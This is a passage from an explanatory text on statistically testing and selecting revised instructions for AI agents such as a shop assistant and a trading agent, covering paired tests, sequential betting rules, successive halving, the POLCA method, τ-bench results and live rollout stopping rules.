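pairs. The trader's owner could run one paper portfolio under each instruction on the same days. Each might vary by 2% a day, but if they hold mostly the same shares, the difference between them might vary by only 0.5%. Detecting an edge of 0.1% a day then takes

$$\frac{7.84 \times 0.5^2}{0.1^2} = 196$$

days, or about nine months, compared with about 6,270 days per instruction without pairing.

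This requires a correlation of about 0.97. If the two instructions lead to very different portfolios, with a correlation of 0.5, the test takes 3,136 days. Pairing is therefore most useful for small edits, such as a change to one rule.

For the shop agent, the informative requests are the ones where only one instruction succeeds. Suppose only the new instruction succeeds on 20% of requests and only the old one succeeds on 10%. The variance of the difference is $0.30 - 0.10^2 = 0.29$, so the test needs 228 requests under each instruction instead of 385. Pairing can't remove the agent's own randomness. If half the requests succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, two runs of the same instruction disagree on 18% of requests.

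The developer should also give the simulated customer the same brief in both runs and, where possible, use the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. A shared seed can make the same tool fail in both runs, although it helps less once the conversations diverge.

Pairing is impossible when the agent's actions under one instruction change the conditions for testing the other. The shop can't serve the real Mei twice from the same starting point, and a trader whose orders move prices can't test two instructions independently in the same market. The shop can still flip a coin to assign each new customer to an instruction. This tests both instructions in the same busy week, but it needs the full 385 customers for each.

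### When to accept a new instruction

Checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks significant raises the false-alarm rate. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, avoids this by treating the paired test as a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and run both instructions on one task after another.
2. Ignore any task on which both succeed or both fail.
3. If only the new instruction succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the old one succeeds, halve it.
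4. Accept the new instruction when the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the new instruction is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the program checks. This guarantee applies to one fixed candidate on fresh tasks. A loop that tests 100 candidates that are no better may still accept about five. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the tasks, voids the guarantee.

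Eight wins in a row are enough for the test to accept the new instruction. In the shop example, where it wins two-thirds of the disagreements, acceptance takes roughly 80 disagreements, or about 270 requests. But if it wins less than about 63%, the wealth tends to shrink, so the test will usually reject a real but modest improvement even with unlimited tasks. Smaller bets would make such improvements detectable but slow down the test for large ones.

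ZayxShawn tested PACE with small Qwen models on school mathematics. When no real improvement was available, the keep-if-better rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them showed no benefit in a separate check. PACE made less than one change per run. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy under keep-if-better, but Hu and Tang's main runs didn't reproduce such a loss.

Strict tests lower final scores when good edits are available. When sorting questions by type, with 16 selection tasks, Hu and Tang's loops ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower under a conventional paired test than under keep-if-better. Choosing a candidate on half the tasks and confirming it on the other half did 1.6 points worse on average across four settings, which could be due to chance.

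The right threshold depends on how good the optimizer model's edits usually are. If edits have an average true effect of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and each measured gain has independent random error $e$, the best rule for a single decision is to accept a measured gain above

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Accepting every edit with a positive measured gain is best only if the average edit has no effect. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. Suppose the average edit lowers the shop's success rate by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The measured gain needed to accept an edit is then about 2.6 points after 385 conversations with each instruction, and 20 points after 49.

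Hu and Tang set such thresholds using data from earlier runs. This improved isolated decisions on fresh tasks, but complete runs ended 2.1 points below runs that used keep-if-better (standard error 1.1). Reusing the selection tasks may explain this. If luck inflated the current instruction's score on those tasks, a new instruction already has a harder time beating it. Hu and Tang consider this explanation consistent with their data but didn't isolate it as the cause.

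### Dividing the tests among many candidates

Comparing eight or ten instructions is a bandit problem. In simulation, only the quality of the final pick matters, not the agent's success during the trials, so the task is best-arm identification. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) connected best-arm identification to prompts, and Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed the approach for a fixed budget of trials in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. They argue that UCB is a poor fit because it is designed to earn rewards during the trials.

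One of their methods, sequential halving (also called successive halving), repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates. With eight instructions and 960 simulated conversations, it works like this:

| Round | Instructions left | Conversations each | Conversations in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 3 | 2 | 160 | 320 |

An equal split would give each of the eight instructions 120 conversations. Successive halving, which drops the lower-scoring half after each round, gives each finalist 280 in total, so more of the testing goes to the close decisions. *GAAPO* (2025) points out that it can also drop a good candidate early. If one instruction succeeds 50% of the time and the other seven 40%, the best has about a 12% chance of being eliminated in the first round.

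Some methods drop candidates continuously instead of in rounds. *CAPO* (2025) uses racing, which stops testing a prompt as soon as it appears poor, and cut evaluations by 44% on average. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, Shi and colleagues' two basic methods improved performance by an average of 3 to 16% over earlier selection methods. Finding the best candidate gets harder as the pool grows, so adding weak drafts can make the final choice worse.

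Testing also competes with writing new drafts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, estimate a task's noise $\sigma$ from 16 trials and then test every candidate on the same

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2$$

tasks, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. This aims for a standard error of about 10 points per score. With 250 trials and two drafts per round, 10 tasks allow 11 rounds and 25 tasks allow four.

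When trials are very scarce, making many rough comparisons can work better than making a few precise ones. The optimizer BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% over seven benchmarks and five models, compared with 61.5% for OPRO, the best alternative, 59.9% for GEPA, and 59.0% for the original prompt. GEPA returned the original prompt in 86% of its runs, because its first validation pass can use up such a small budget. BudgetAPO accepted any prompt that scored higher on its small set of tasks, and 13% of the new prompts it returned scored more than a point below the original on held-out tasks.

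It may be better to let a program, rather than the optimizer model, divide the trials between new candidates and retests. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models 60 noisy measurements each to search for the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. On an artificial landscape, three models used 75 to 94% of their measurements to retest candidates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. A simple scripted rule used 24% and made a better final pick than any of the five models. Saving Gemini's last round for retests recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by picking the wrong candidate, so retesting has to continue throughout the search. The right amount of retesting varied, though, and on two real protein datasets the best scripted rules hardly retested at all.

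### POLCA

POLCA, the method of Ren and colleagues, combines writing new instructions with retesting old ones. It works as follows:

1. Keep every accepted instruction in memory with the running mean of all its scores.
2. Draw a small random batch of tasks. Take the instructions with the highest means, run them on the batch, and update their means.
3. Have a language model, the summarizer, read successful and failed episodes from the whole memory and write general advice.
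4. For each selected instruction, give the optimizer model its latest results and this advice, and have it write a new version.
5. Convert each new version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Discard any version closer than a distance $\varepsilon$ to one already in memory or to another new version the filter has accepted.
6. Run the remaining versions on the same batch and add them to memory.
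7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the instruction with the highest mean.

Steps 2 and 6 use the same batch, which makes the comparison between old and new instructions fair. Instructions with high running means are tested more often, so a lucky high score is corrected more reliably than an unlucky low one. In the τ-bench experiment, each batch had two pass-or-fail tasks, so a good new instruction could easily start with a mean of 0 and not be tested again for a long time. A mediocre one that passed both would start at 1, and step 7 could return it if the budget ran out before a retest. Requiring a minimum number of trials before returning an instruction would prevent this.

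The similarity filter saves trials that would otherwise go to near-copies. On τ-bench, both the filter and the summarizer improved performance, and in tests of different values of $\varepsilon$, results were worst without the filter. Ren and colleagues also trained models to predict scores from the embeddings, but picking by predicted score did worse than picking by the running mean.

Their convergence proof covers a simplified version that handles one instruction at a time and ranks instructions by UCB instead of the plain mean. Let $B$ be the maximum expected reward. Over $n$ iterations, the expected number of times this version selects an instruction at least $\gamma$ below $B$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

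$$(C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{noise}})\log n.$$

The cost of finding improvements is

$$C_{\text{search}} = \frac{B}{2\gamma\delta_0}.$$

This part assumes that whenever an instruction is at least $\gamma$ below the maximum, the optimizer model has a chance of at least $\delta_0$ of improving it by more than $\gamma$. The cost of noise is

$$C_{\text{noise}} = 64\,N_\varepsilon\left(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

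In this part, we assume that scores have a known noise level $\sigma$ and no extreme outliers, and that the filter allows at most $N_\varepsilon$ distinct instructions.

With $B=1$, $\gamma=0.1$, $\delta_0=0.1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $N_\varepsilon=20$, the search part is 50 and the noise part is 32,000. The constants are too loose to predict a real budget, but these values suggest that telling instructions apart can take far more of the budget than writing them. Without noise, only the search part remains.

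The assumption about improvement is strong, since an optimizer model may be unable to fix an instruction at all. The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't reject a better instruction once the optimizer has written it. This assumption could fail for text, because "ask before changing an order" and "ask after changing an order" may have similar embeddings but opposite effects.

### What the τ-bench scores support

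Ren and colleagues optimized a retail agent's instruction on ten τ-bench tasks, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as both the agent and the optimizer. They then tested the best instruction from each method on all 115 retail tasks:

| Instruction | Ten training tasks | Other 105 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.348 | 0.392 |
| GEPA | 0.557 | 0.417 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.373 | 0.422 |
| POLCA | 0.575 | 0.425 |

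POLCA gained 22.7 points on the training tasks and 3.3 on new tasks. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program, gained 2.5 points on the training tasks and 3.0 on the new ones. POLCA's gain was therefore 20.2 points larger than OpenEvolve's on the training tasks, but only 0.3 points larger on new tasks.

Ren and colleagues measured the training scores in separate tests, so lucky trials during the search don't explain the gap. More likely, the instructions fit those ten tasks too closely.

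The margins on the other 105 tasks are too small to rank the three methods. Even with ten trials per task, random variation between runs alone could give the difference between two instructions' scores a standard error of about two points. POLCA's leads of 0.3 points over OpenEvolve and 0.8 points over GEPA are well below that. Its 3.3-point gain over the original instruction is more encouraging but still uncertain. Each method was also represented only by its best instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how reliably it would find another one as good.

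POLCA did better than the alternatives on three other benchmarks, though its HotpotQA scores come from the same 100 questions it used for optimization. There is good evidence that it searches efficiently on a given set of tasks, but weak evidence that its instructions are better for new customers.

### Late outcomes and live customers

If each outcome takes a week to arrive, the number of rounds matters more than the number of trials. Testing ten revisions one after another takes ten weeks, while testing them in two parallel batches of five takes two. Sequential halving from eight candidates takes three weeks, while dropping one candidate at a time takes seven.

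Testing drafts in parallel loses some learning, because later drafts in a batch can't use the results of earlier ones. On a code-translation benchmark, Ren and colleagues found that a sequential method at first did slightly better than POLCA for the same number of evaluations. POLCA did better for the same number of evaluation rounds, which is the fairer comparison when outcomes are slow to arrive.

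In live use, testing a worse instruction also harms customers. If the shop gives 385 customers an instruction that succeeds 10 points less often, about 38 more of them will leave without a solution. Sending only 10% of customers to the new instruction limits the harm. If that instruction always fails, the shop loses four successes a day instead of 20. But detecting a rise from 40% to 50% then takes about 217 customers on the new instruction, and 22 days instead of eight at the shop's usual rate.

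Reusing old records can avoid some of these trials. *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) describes a robot that chooses among prompts and language models while it works. Comparing them by offline replay gave a lower average cost and less regret than trying them with UCB. Replay suits this task because an apartment's layout stays the same whichever prompt guides the robot, whereas a customer's replies in a conversation can change with the prompt.

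### When to stop and when to go back

The shop needs its stopping rules before it sees any results, because otherwise it may keep testing until a favorite wins. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Choose one finalist in simulation. Compare it with the current instruction on fresh simulated requests, and reject it if it breaks a fixed rule, such as the limit on refunds.
2. Assign live customers to the two instructions by a coin flip until each has 385. Stop immediately if the new one breaks a fixed rule.
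3. Check once for harm at 200 customers each. Go back to the old instruction if the new one trails by 10 points or more.
4. After 385 customers each, return everyone to the old instruction and wait for late complaints. Adopt the new instruction only if it then leads by at least 7 points.
5. Stop revising when three finalists in a row fail the live test. Start again if the success rate falls noticeably.

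If the two instructions are equally good, the check in step 3 causes an unnecessary return about 2% of the time. If the new one is 20 points worse, the check catches it about 98% of the time. Step 4 adopts an instruction with a true lead of 10 points about 80% of the time. The chance that three such instructions all fail is only 0.8%, so step 5 is good evidence that the optimizer model has stopped producing gains of that size. Smaller gains may remain, but the shop would need a much larger test to find them.

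The loop should write its next draft from the best instruction so far, even if a newer one exists. Ding and colleagues found that validation accuracy varied too much for the latest prompt to be a safe default. Ren and colleagues prove a related result for rewards without noise. Suppose the agent needs four improvements, and each edit has a 20% chance of producing one. Starting each draft from the best instruction takes at most 20 edits on average, compared with about 780 when starting from the latest in the worst case, where any failed edit undoes all earlier progress. When scores are noisy, an instruction may have the highest score by luck, so the loop should score it again on fresh tasks before returning to it.

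The trader's owner can test the old and new instructions in paper portfolios over the same 20 days. If the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5%, an instruction that is better by 0.1% a day will finish ahead about 81% of the time. After switching, the owner can keep running the old instruction on paper and go back to it if the live portfolio falls more than 4.5% behind within 20 days, which is about two standard deviations of the 20-day difference. The owner would need to count trading costs the same way for both portfolios.

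Going back to the old instruction doesn't undo what the agent did under the new one. The shop's refunds have already gone out, and the trader still holds the shares it bought. The owner should decide before the switch whether the trader will resume the old instruction with those shares or with cash.
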